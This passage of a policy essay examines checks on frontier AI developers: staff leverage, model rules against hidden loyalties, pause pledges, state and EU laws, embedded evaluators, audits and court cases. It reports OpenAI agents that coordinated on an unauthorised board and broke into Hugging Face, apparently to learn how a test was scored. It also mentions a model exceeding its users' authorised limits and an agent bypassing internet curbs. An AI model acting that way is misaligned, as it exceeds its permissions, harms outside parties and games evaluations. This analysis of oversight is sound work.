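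The similar titles suggest that staff and executives shared a concern, but they don't show that the letter changed Amodei's mind. Employees who want slower development are in a weaker position than those who wanted Altman back. OpenAI's staff could credibly threaten to leave because Microsoft offered them a way to continue the same work. If a researcher leaves because she thinks development is too fast, the companies most eager to hire her are in the same race. Her threat to leave works only if many colleagues would stop working on frontier models altogether, or if her employer can't replace her.

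AI could make employees easier to replace. Forethought therefore wants them to keep some influence over development even after a company could do without them. It also recommends that companies share information about their systems' abilities with a significant number of staff, and that whistleblowers have secure ways to report and protection from retaliation. These measures make it harder for executives to keep a decision secret, though they don't allow employees to block it.

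### Rules built into the models

If AI systems replace employees who might have refused an order, developers could train the systems to refuse it too. Forethought and Cotra propose several checks of this kind.

| Proposal | What it should prevent | Who would hold the check | Who could remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models that put the law above executives' orders | Leaders using AI workers to seize power illegally | The people who write, train and test the model's rules | The company, unless a law or contract requires it |
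| Audits for secret loyalties | A model serving one person or group while appearing neutral | Independent auditors | The company, by refusing them access |
| Access limits that bind executives | One person using a powerful model without safeguards or witnesses | Security staff and several approvers | Executives, if the board and staff let them |
| Outside access to models used internally | A few people having sole use of far better AI | Customers, auditors or public bodies | The company, unless a law requires it |

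Cotra's version of the first proposal requires companies to train their models to obey the law rather than the company. It also includes internal controls that make it hard for anyone, including the chief executive, to secretly train the models differently. She thinks a third party must verify that companies comply.

An AI model that obeys the law can still do harm. Forethought imagines a company where engineers want a model to follow ethical rules as well as legal ones, but managers reject this because it would harm productivity. The model then refuses illegal orders but carries out harmful ones that no law forbids, such as giving the next model a hidden loyalty. Forethought therefore wants explicit bans on helping with hidden loyalties or bypassing a company's security, even if no law forbids these acts.

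The law can also be unclear when a decision is urgent. On the night South Korea's president declared martial law, a military AI system would have had to assess whether the decree was legal before any court had ruled on it. The legal position was much clearer after the National Assembly voted to end martial law. The value of training models to obey the law also depends on who controls the law. This training protects people from illegal uses of power, so it would have helped less in Hungary, where the governing party had enough votes to rewrite the constitution.

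Auditors checking for secret loyalties look for goals that a model hides during ordinary testing. Forethought wants them to examine the model's internals and training data, and preferably the training code and a record of changes to it. It prefers independent auditors because a company's own staff have a conflict of interest. If a company won't let outsiders see everything, Forethought suggests that internal teams do the full audit and outsiders do a more limited one. This arrangement is better than nothing, but a chief executive who wanted a secretly loyal model would have power over the internal team's careers.

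Access limits are meant to apply to the most senior people too. A company could require several people to approve any use of a model without its usual safeguards, and record how it is used. It could also avoid creating such models. These limits slow research, and Forethought expects executives to be able to abolish inefficient limits more easily. It therefore recommends research on security measures that take little of researchers' time.

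Cotra proposes that companies sell any model they use internally, which would give the public the same tools as the company's leaders. This would be too risky for a model that is very good at hacking, since criminals could buy it too. Forethought instead proposes that access depend on the danger. People who protect critical systems would get hacking tools before anyone else, and employees and auditors would get the systems used for AI research. Forethought would usually make tools for political and business strategy widely available, but in risky cases would limit them to groups that include all political parties. Stix and colleagues recommend giving government agencies information about internal models and their safeguards, and suggest that companies might receive access to energy and better security in return.

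Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of these checks. It still expects them to help, partly because when a company and a government write limits into a contract, neither can change them alone. It also thinks some leaders would seize power only if it were easy, so making it harder might be enough to stop them. It argues that leaders have a reason to support these checks now, while none of them knows who will be in a position to seize power. That reason is weaker for a company that expects to win the AI race.

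### Anthropic's abandoned pledge to pause

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, Anthropic pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. A complete rewrite took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies on published safety roadmaps and risk reports instead.

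A reasonable argument for the change is that if a careful company stops alone, less careful ones may take the lead, and the public may end up less safe. But the competition Anthropic cited was predictable, since a pledge to pause is useful mainly when a company has something to lose by pausing. The new condition also makes a pause least likely when the race is closest and companies are most tempted to hurry.

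Anthropic didn't need an outsider's permission to make the change. Under earlier versions of the policy, its board could approve amendments after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which had no veto. Because the pledge was in writing, journalists, customers and employees could see what Anthropic had given up and criticise it. The prospect of such criticism didn't stop Anthropic in this case, though it may discourage some other changes.

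On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to pace the training and deployment of AI systems for as long as necessary to be confident that they were safe. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes him saying the company "will not bend to either business or political pressure". These statements are hard to reconcile with a policy under which a competitor's progress can be a reason not to pause. He may have meant that Anthropic would delay a particular unsafe model, not slow down overall. Either way, Anthropic itself would judge how much time is necessary.

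### OpenAI's shelved model

In late September 2026 OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) attributes the decision to internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the limits its users had authorised. The company's leaders gave up a nearly finished product during a close race, which shows that internal testing can affect an important decision.

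It is less clear that the tests restrained anyone. OpenAI may have shelved the model because of its own safety rules, or because it feared losing customers, facing more scrutiny from legislators and causing another scandal. A model that exceeds its instructions is a bad product as well as a dangerous one, and business customers might not have trusted it. Earlier that month, a US senator had also opened an inquiry into a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, as Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026).

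Delaying one release was also a limited sacrifice for OpenAI, because it could still sell GPT-6 Astra, one of the leading models. Anthropic's old pledge could have required a much greater sacrifice, which was to stop developing better models while its competitors continued.

Shelving a release also doesn't necessarily stop a company from using the model internally. A few days earlier, OpenAI had said it would pause most work in which its most capable models used tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI would decide when its safeguards were good enough for that work to resume.

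OpenAI's leaders chose to stop a release, and Anthropic's chose to drop a pledge. There is no public evidence in either case that someone inside the company blocked a decision its leaders were determined to make. The OpenAI case is still encouraging, because leaders who don't want to cause harm can be persuaded by test results. But we can't infer much from it about how the same tests would restrain an executive who wanted to misuse a model and could replace the testers.

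## Laws, regulators and auditors over AI developers

An *external check* is a limit that a law, regulator, auditor or court imposes on a company from outside. Its main attraction is that an executive who can replace his own company's testers cannot replace California's attorney general or the European Commission. But outsiders can also depend on the company. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Andersen approved accounts that hid large debts, and Enron collapsed in 2001.

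Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, could see the company's books, but access alone did not make it a good check. To judge an external check, we need to know who appoints and pays the checker, what the checker may see, who receives the findings, and what happens if they are bad. The table gives this information for six checks on frontier AI developers. One of them, California's SB 813, is a bill, and the table covers the version a state senator introduced in 2025.

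| Check | Who appoints the checker | Who pays | What the checker may see | Who receives the findings | What follows from a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | The public | Documents and the model itself, including source code | The Commission | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; an order to restrict or withdraw the model |
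| California's SB 53 | Nobody: the developer assesses itself and reports to the state | The developer | What the developer publishes, plus confidential reports on incidents and internal use | The public and the state's emergency office | The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | The state, which sets up an oversight office | Large developers, through charges | Published safety plans and incident reports | The public and the office | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
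| SB 813 | The developer, from private bodies the state approves | The developer | What the private body's rules require | The private body | Loss of certification and of its protection from some lawsuits |
| White House accord | The developer | Left to the developer | Enough to judge whether safety controls work | A committee of the company's board | The committee should see that the company fixes the problem |
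| METR inside Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's donors | Internal tools and staff, with some exclusions | Anthropic and the public | Nothing automatic |

Of the checks covered here, only the EU's lets a public body both choose the checker and take a model off the market.

### What the laws require

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not fine developers until 2 August 2026. If a company's documents are insufficient, the Commission can examine the model or appoint independent experts to do so.

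However, the Act mainly covers models that a company puts on the European market. It largely does not apply to models that a company keeps for its own research, which are the kind the company's leaders could most easily misuse.

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers part of this gap. Its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. The law also protects whistleblowers. But state officials can't test the models themselves, so they rely mostly on what developers tell them.

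SB 53 also lets each developer write much of the standard it must meet. The state can penalise a company for breaking its own framework, so a vague promise is safer for the company than a strict one. Anthropic wrote a separate "frontier compliance framework" alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the commentator Mowshowitz (who publishes as thezvi), reports a complaint by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin that the separate document is weaker and contains nothing binding on internal deployment. Mowshowitz suspects that companies will write one document for the law and another that they take seriously.

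The penalties are small for companies of this size. Anthropic took in roughly $35 billion in the year to September 2026, judging by its staff numbers and revenue per employee. It therefore takes in the equivalent of California's maximum penalty for one violation in about 15 minutes. The EU's maximum would be about $1 billion. A lawsuit can still hurt a developer by exposing its records and alarming its customers.

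New York's RAISE Act has similar duties but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so nobody could enforce its main duties in 2026. Illinois also has a transparency measure, SB 315. Anthropic supported it and the California and New York laws, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

The 2025 version of AB 1405, another California bill, would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and would let the public report their misconduct. This could help customers avoid bad auditors, but it wouldn't require any developer to hire an auditor.

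### What outsiders learned about the Hugging Face attack

During a test of their hacking ability in July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face was the first outside OpenAI to learn that something had gone wrong, and it disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, a week after the attack had ended, OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible.

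OpenAI then let two AI safety nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. METR's August 2026 report found that about 1,200 agents supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked. OpenAI published its own account on the same day, so it is hard to tell how much it would have discovered or disclosed without the investigators.

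It is clearer that the investigators improved the evidence. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that they had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They noticed gaps in the data and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. If OpenAI had held them to two days, they would have had to report on incomplete records.

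OpenAI also removed some confidential information from the report. METR and Redwood stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually received, but they admitted that their drafting was shaped by a worry that developers might stop inviting outsiders in after serious incidents if the report were too uncomfortable. Enron's auditor depended on its client for fees, and even a nonprofit that takes no fee may depend on the developer for access, which only a law can guarantee.

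Reporting laws might not have revealed the attack either, because agents can do a great deal of hacking without causing what SB 53 defines as a critical incident. A loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or injury. An attack that hurts nobody and does less than $1 billion of damage generally counts only if the model also deceived its developer in a way that materially increased the risk of catastrophe, and did so outside a test meant to provoke deception.

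In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, he called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A state that cannot inspect a developer can still sue it, though California sued four months after the attack.

### Evaluators inside the company

Dario Amodei gave two reasons for writing *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September. One was the attack, and the other was that AI had begun to speed up its own development. The first step in his plan was to have outside evaluators work permanently inside each frontier developer. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that he offered them desks, badges, company laptops, direct contact with employees and the right to publish without Anthropic's editorial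 control. Anthropic could remove sensitive information, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable.

Amodei compared the evaluators to the bank examiners who work alongside a bank's own staff. In The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he says the evaluators could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to. His other two steps, coordination across the industry and between governments, depend on people he does not control. Sam Altman replied the same day that evaluators with "employee-like access" were a great idea and that OpenAI would "do the same", according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’*.

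President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of protection. The company monitors its models, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again, and an independent board committee receives both sets of findings. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The accord names no common auditor and sets no testing method.

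How much the accord adds depends heavily on the board. At Anthropic, a bad report would reach a safety committee whose members Amodei can't easily remove. At Meta, it would reach directors whom Mark Zuckerberg can replace, because he controls most of the shareholders' votes.

### Whether the companies kept their pledges

Amodei and Altman made their promises before they had negotiated the details. Reuters' sources said that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared trade secrets would reach competitors. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. By then, more than 200 researchers had signed a public letter demanding that evaluators control their own findings.

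Anthropic announced its terms with METR, an outside evaluator, on 15 October. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees received office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk teams. They may not see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of Anthropic's models. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

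These terms are much better than the ones METR used to get. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that in its early work on GPT-4 and Claude, METR had signed confidentiality agreements and had no right to tell outsiders what it found. METR also has its own money, and reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

But METR was the only evaluator to get this much access. SecureBio, a nonprofit that reviewed the part of Anthropic's August risk report on chemical and biological weapons, was in the lowest of Anthropic's three access tiers, where an evaluator needs the company's approval to publish. Jacob Krell, a security specialist quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, thinks METR's team of six is too small to audit a frontier developer, and notes that large banks have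 whole teams of resident examiners. Bank examiners also work for an agency that can order a bank to change what it is doing, while METR can only publish its findings.

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, with four organisations:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models try to undermine their developers' control. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will work there for four months.
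- METR will make two assessments of alignment and monitoring, focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce will review the tests OpenAI uses to check its models' behaviour, in a six-week pilot according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish what it finds.

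These assessors don't have an employee's access. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This is a serious flaw if the purpose is to catch misconduct by executives, because such an employee could not report it to Apollo without OpenAI knowing first.

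OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme doesn't meet Altman's pledge. That seems right, since Anthropic had largely kept its promise with one evaluator by December 2026, while OpenAI had started something narrower and temporary. Apollo did secure the right to publicly explain the limits it worked under, so readers can at least tell how much its conclusions cover.

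### Audits with levels of assurance

An evaluator's report is hard to use if readers can't tell how thorough the evaluation was. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to make this clear. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mostly judge only a particular system. At the higher levels, they rely less on the company's word and examine the whole organisation.

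Level 1 matches the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the baseline for every frontier developer. Level 2, their near-term goal for the leading companies, gives auditors more private information and covers risks across the company. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, and only at level 4 could auditors rule out significant deception by the company.

That limit matters for concentrated power because an executive who was secretly training a model to be loyal to him would be deceiving the auditors, and nobody can yet carry out an audit that would reliably expose him. Audits at the first two levels are better suited to a company that is careless or too optimistic. They might still catch a scheming executive who made a mistake, and he would have to fool more people.

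The proposal covers four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by a model, theft of models or data, and wider social harms such as addiction. Auditors would check a company's claims about these risks and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would also look at models used only inside the company and at how executives make decisions about safety. A finding would expire when its assumptions stopped being true, for instance after a major update to the model.

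To keep auditors independent, Brundage and colleagues want them to disclose their financial ties, wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs, and work under standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. Such shopping can make a dangerous flaw in a model much more likely to stay hidden. If each auditor has an 80 per cent chance of finding the flaw, a single auditor will miss it 20 per cent of the time. If the company can hire three auditors who work independently of one another and publish only the most favourable report, the flaw stays hidden whenever at least one of them misses it, which happens 49 per cent of the time.

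They also propose a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after Enron's collapse. The new body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. Insurers and government buyers could encourage developers to accept audits by requiring them for cover or contracts.

The company's board and executives, and sometimes regulators, would receive the full report, while the public would get a summary or a redacted version. This protects trade secrets, but the arrangement is weak if the executives are the problem and no regulator receives the full version. Several contributors to the proposal work at METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which could gain work and influence from it. These contributors also know better than most people what auditors can't currently see.

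### Licensed private regulators

Dean Ball, a policy researcher who also contributed to the auditing paper, proposes that the government license private bodies to set safety standards and certify the developers that meet them (Ball, 2025, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*). Joining would be voluntary, but certified developers would be protected from tort claims (lawsuits seeking compensation for harm) when customers misuse their models.

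Ball thinks a single government regulator would adapt too slowly to AI. Several private bodies could try different standards and ways of checking them, and the government could learn which worked. The original version of SB 813 used much the same idea. Fathom, where Ball was a fellow, backed the bill.

Developers might choose the most lenient private body. To prevent this, Ball proposes that the government review these bodies and be able to revoke the licence of one that ignored violations. A developer that behaved recklessly or deceitfully would also lose its protection. These safeguards depend on officials who can recognise a lax standard, so the government would still need some expertise, though less than it would without the plan.

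The reward works only if developers fear being sued. Suppose a developer sees a 5 per cent chance of losing a $1 billion case over a customer's misuse. Protection is worth about $50 million to it, so it might accept rules that cost $30 million. If it sees only a 0.1 per cent chance, protection is worth $1 million and it won't join. The plan therefore needs courts willing to hold developers responsible, yet it prevents people harmed by a certified developer's customers from holding that developer responsible.

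Amodei rejects this trade. In a passage of his November essay quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he argues that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from liability. Ball's plan also mainly targets misuse by customers. Lawsuits over customer misuse, and protection from them, would do little to discourage an executive who turned his company's own model against the public. A private body might still detect him if its standards covered how the company used its models internally.

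### Regulating the company instead of the model

The EU decides which models need the most scrutiny mainly by how much computing power was used to train them. Ball argues that this kind of rule goes out of date quickly. Developers update models almost weekly, so it is unclear when one model ends and another begins. Computing also gets cheaper, so a threshold that covers three giant companies today may cover many small ones in a few years. Models that improved through extra training in reasoning fell below some earlier thresholds even though they were clearly at the frontier.

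Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan developed an alternative in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They would regulate the company itself, with a trigger such as its annual spending on AI research and development determining whether the rules apply. The rules could cover its security, its internal decisions and every model it builds, including those it never releases.

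This fits the danger of concentrated power better, because an abuse by a company's leaders needn't involve any particular model or any product. But which companies are covered depends on the trigger. SB 53 and the RAISE Act combine a test of computing power with a threshold of $500 million in annual revenue. By April 2025 Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded after leaving OpenAI, had raised about $3 billion without selling a product. A revenue test would miss such a company, but a test of research spending might catch it.

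A spending test would also miss a small team that found a much cheaper way to build a frontier model. One remedy is to keep a test of models' abilities as a second trigger, though this would bring back some of the problems Ball wanted to avoid. Regulating the whole company gives officials a reason to look into almost anything it does, which is useful against a dangerous executive, but dangerous officials could misuse that power.

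### Why companies prefer voluntary or federal rules

The best argument for voluntary rules is that they can take effect faster than laws. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 but could not fine a developer of general-purpose models under it until more than five years later. By contrast, OpenAI announced its four assessors seven weeks after signing the White House accord.

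But a company can withdraw a voluntary promise just as quickly, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause. By November Amodei wanted both kinds of rule. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI development from becoming fully automated, and rules to slow progress at the frontier. Amodei still thinks stopping development would be a mistake, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

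Companies also say that separate rules in each state are expensive to follow, especially for small firms. Lawmakers tried to spare small firms with the $500 million revenue threshold, but Lawfare reports that start-ups say they still face higher compliance costs. One reason might be that large customers pass their own obligations on to suppliers. The argument is much weaker when the largest developers make it, because the cost of filing reports in three states is trivial for Anthropic or OpenAI.

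A single federal law would settle the matter if it were at least as strict as the state laws it replaced, but critics doubt that it would be. Anthropic sent Congress a draft bill that leaked in 2026, and according to Mowshowitz it would have overridden so much state law that it was not clearly better than passing nothing. Amodei's November essay says that a federal law should mainly set a minimum standard, with states free to go further in most areas. That would be better for the public, though the draft suggests that Anthropic was willing to accept a law that left states less freedom.

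Amodei's second step, in which companies would agree to limit the pace of progress, would require the federal government to grant an exemption from competition law.

### Capture, expertise and too much power

Amodei's boldest proposal is an agency that could block or withdraw a dangerous model. The Decoder reports that in June 2026 he offered the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, as a template. The FAA has failed in a way that an AI regulator might. It delegated much of the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's employees, partly because Boeing had more people who understood the aircraft. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

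An AI agency would have even more trouble finding experts, because frontier developers pay researchers far more than governments do. Officials who hope to work for a developer later may also be reluctant to anger it. Public money for evaluators such as METR would help, as would a rule that officials must wait before joining a company they have regulated. The agency would still know less than the developer, but it doesn't need equal knowledge to require the developer to explain why a model is safe and refuse permission if the explanation is poor.

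An agency strong enough to regulate AI developers would itself hold great power. A president who controlled it could delay the models of a company that had refused him something and approve those of its rival. The Defense Department's break with Anthropic in February 2026 makes this more than a theoretical worry. A government could also use the agency's right to inspect models to obtain hacking tools.

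Weak regulators, such as the California officials who read SB 53 reports, are safer in this respect because they can't do much to a company they dislike. They also have little power to stop a dangerous one. Dividing the work between two bodies may keep some of a stronger regulator's power while reducing the danger. One body could test models and another could decide whether to block them, on narrow grounds and with published reasons that the developer could challenge in court.

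Having several regulators also helps, provided no single government appoints them all. A US president can't order the European Commission to ignore a bad test result, or stop New York's officials from asking about an incident that a federal agency has overlooked. A federal law that overrode state laws would remove some of these regulators. Whether simpler rules are worth that loss depends partly on how much people trust whoever will control the federal agency in ten years.

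## AI developers in court

Judges impose the penalties under some new AI laws, such as California's SB 53. Older laws on charities, free speech, government purchasing and monopolies also apply to AI developers. In 2025 and 2026, judges applied these older laws to decide disputes over OpenAI's structure, the US government's treatment of Anthropic, and the market power of Google and Meta.

### Musk's case against OpenAI

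OpenAI started as a charity, so its leaders may not use its assets for private gain. That duty is hard to enforce because OpenAI's stated beneficiary is humanity, and an ordinary member of the public has no *standing* (the legal right to bring a case) to sue on humanity's behalf. American states mostly leave enforcement to their attorneys general, partly because charities could otherwise face lawsuits from anyone who disliked a decision. Donors can sue only in limited circumstances, such as when a charity abandons the specific purpose they gave money for.

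Elon Musk claimed to be such a donor. He had helped found OpenAI and given it $38 million. In 2024 he sued the company, Altman and Brockman, accusing them of turning a charity into a business that enriched them. OpenAI argued that he had no standing because the money had passed through intermediaries. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected that argument in January 2026 and let the case go to trial.

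Musk wanted the court to return more than $130 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit, remove Altman and Brockman, and undo the company's restructuring, according to *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026). An order to remove Altman might have failed as the board's attempt did in 2023, because the staff could have followed him elsewhere. An order to transfer money or shares would have been much harder to avoid.

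The court never reached that point because the judge adopted an advisory jury's finding that Musk had sued too late. The nine-person jury took about 90 minutes to decide this on 18 May, after a three-week trial. Musk had three years to sue for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, as Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* explains, and the jury thought he had known enough to sue by 2021. Two law professors had testified that they saw nothing wrong with the for-profit arm, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, but the verdict didn't settle whether they were right. Musk said he would appeal.

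Deadlines for lawsuits are reasonable, because investors and employees need to know when a company's decisions can no longer be challenged. But the deadlines also help a company that changes its purpose gradually. Each step may look too small to justify a lawsuit, and by the time the whole change is obvious, the deadline for challenging the early steps may have passed.

Musk now runs xAI, and OpenAI's lawyer called the case a "hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor". A competitive motive wouldn't make Musk's claim wrong. Madison expected ambitious people to enforce limits on their rivals for selfish reasons, and the trial made public hundreds of pages of private emails, messages and notes that OpenAI's leaders would not have volunteered. Still, a rival can sue just to cause trouble. South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026)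 reports that a San Francisco judge dismissed a separate xAI lawsuit in June because xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced an engineer to steal trade secrets. International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* reports that xAI has appealed and that OpenAI has countersued for harassment.

### What the attorneys general obtained

The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, were in a much stronger position than Musk. Nobody could question their standing, and California gives its attorney general ten years to sue over a breach of charitable trust. They also had leverage without going to court, because some investors had made their funding conditional on a restructuring that the two officials could challenge.

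In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that its nonprofit give up control of the business in exchange for shares. In May 2025, after talks with both attorneys general, it said the nonprofit would stay in control. The restructuring went ahead on 28 October 2025, on conditions that Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, set out in a public statement:

- The nonprofit appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
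- On safety and security, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' profits.
- A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can stop the release of a model, even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds.
- The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings and see the information its directors receive.
- OpenAI must notify the attorney general before significant changes to its governance.

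The attorneys general got more from OpenAI without a trial than Musk did with one. A researcher who counted only judgments would miss this, just as Dahl's count of Supreme Court decisions missed the bills that Congress never passed. The attorneys general don't deserve all the credit, because former employees, charities and Musk had also campaigned against the original plan, though none of these campaigners had the power to block it.

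The weakest part of the arrangement is the overlap between the two boards. Jennings required only two of the nonprofit's directors, including the safety committee's chair, to have no seat on the company's board, and gave OpenAI a year to comply. Most of the people who supervise the company can therefore also run it. Attorneys general also have interests of their own. When California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced the safety conditions, he also announced a promise that OpenAI would stay in the state.

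### The Defense Department's action against Anthropic

A court can also protect a developer from the government. A country with ten competing AI companies could still have very little pluralism if one official could ruin any company that refused him.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War. The department used Claude under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 it demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to drop those too. He threatened otherwise to designate the company a supply-chain risk,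 or perhaps to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.

Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth then announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, the ban covered Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which work for the military and supply Anthropic with much of its computing power. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk.

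Other AI developers had little reason to rescue Anthropic, and OpenAI had taken a contract with the Department of War within hours. But because the dispute went to court, the developers' employees and others could file briefs. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists one for Anthropic by OpenAI and Google staff, and others by technology trade associations, retired officers and 149 former judges.

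### The government's case

The government made a serious democratic argument when it asked why a supplier should be able to forbid a lawful use. Voters elect the president, and Congress writes the laws on surveillance and weapons, but nobody elected Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Dahl made a similar complaint about judges who overrule legislatures, and a chief executive is even less accountable than a judge.

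The second argument is that the military can't rely on a model whose maker disapproves of some of its uses. A refusal or delay in combat could lead to deaths. Nobody can tell from a model's code everything it will do, and its developer trains it and supplies each new version. The department pointed out that Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2025, and that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Emil Michael, the official who negotiated with the company, also said Anthropic had wanted officials to call it in real time for permission to make an exception.

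The government argued that judges should defer to the military on supply chain risks. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. agreed in April when it refused to suspend a Pentagon designation of Anthropic as such a risk. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* quotes the judges, who weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial management of military technology during an active conflict.

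These are good reasons for the department to buy from another supplier. Anthropic never disputed the department's right to do so, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch. The reasons also partly support keeping Claude out of contractors' work for the military, since software from a subcontractor can end up in a weapon, but they don't justify forbidding a defence contractor to use Claude for its payroll.

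### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions on 26 March, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand.

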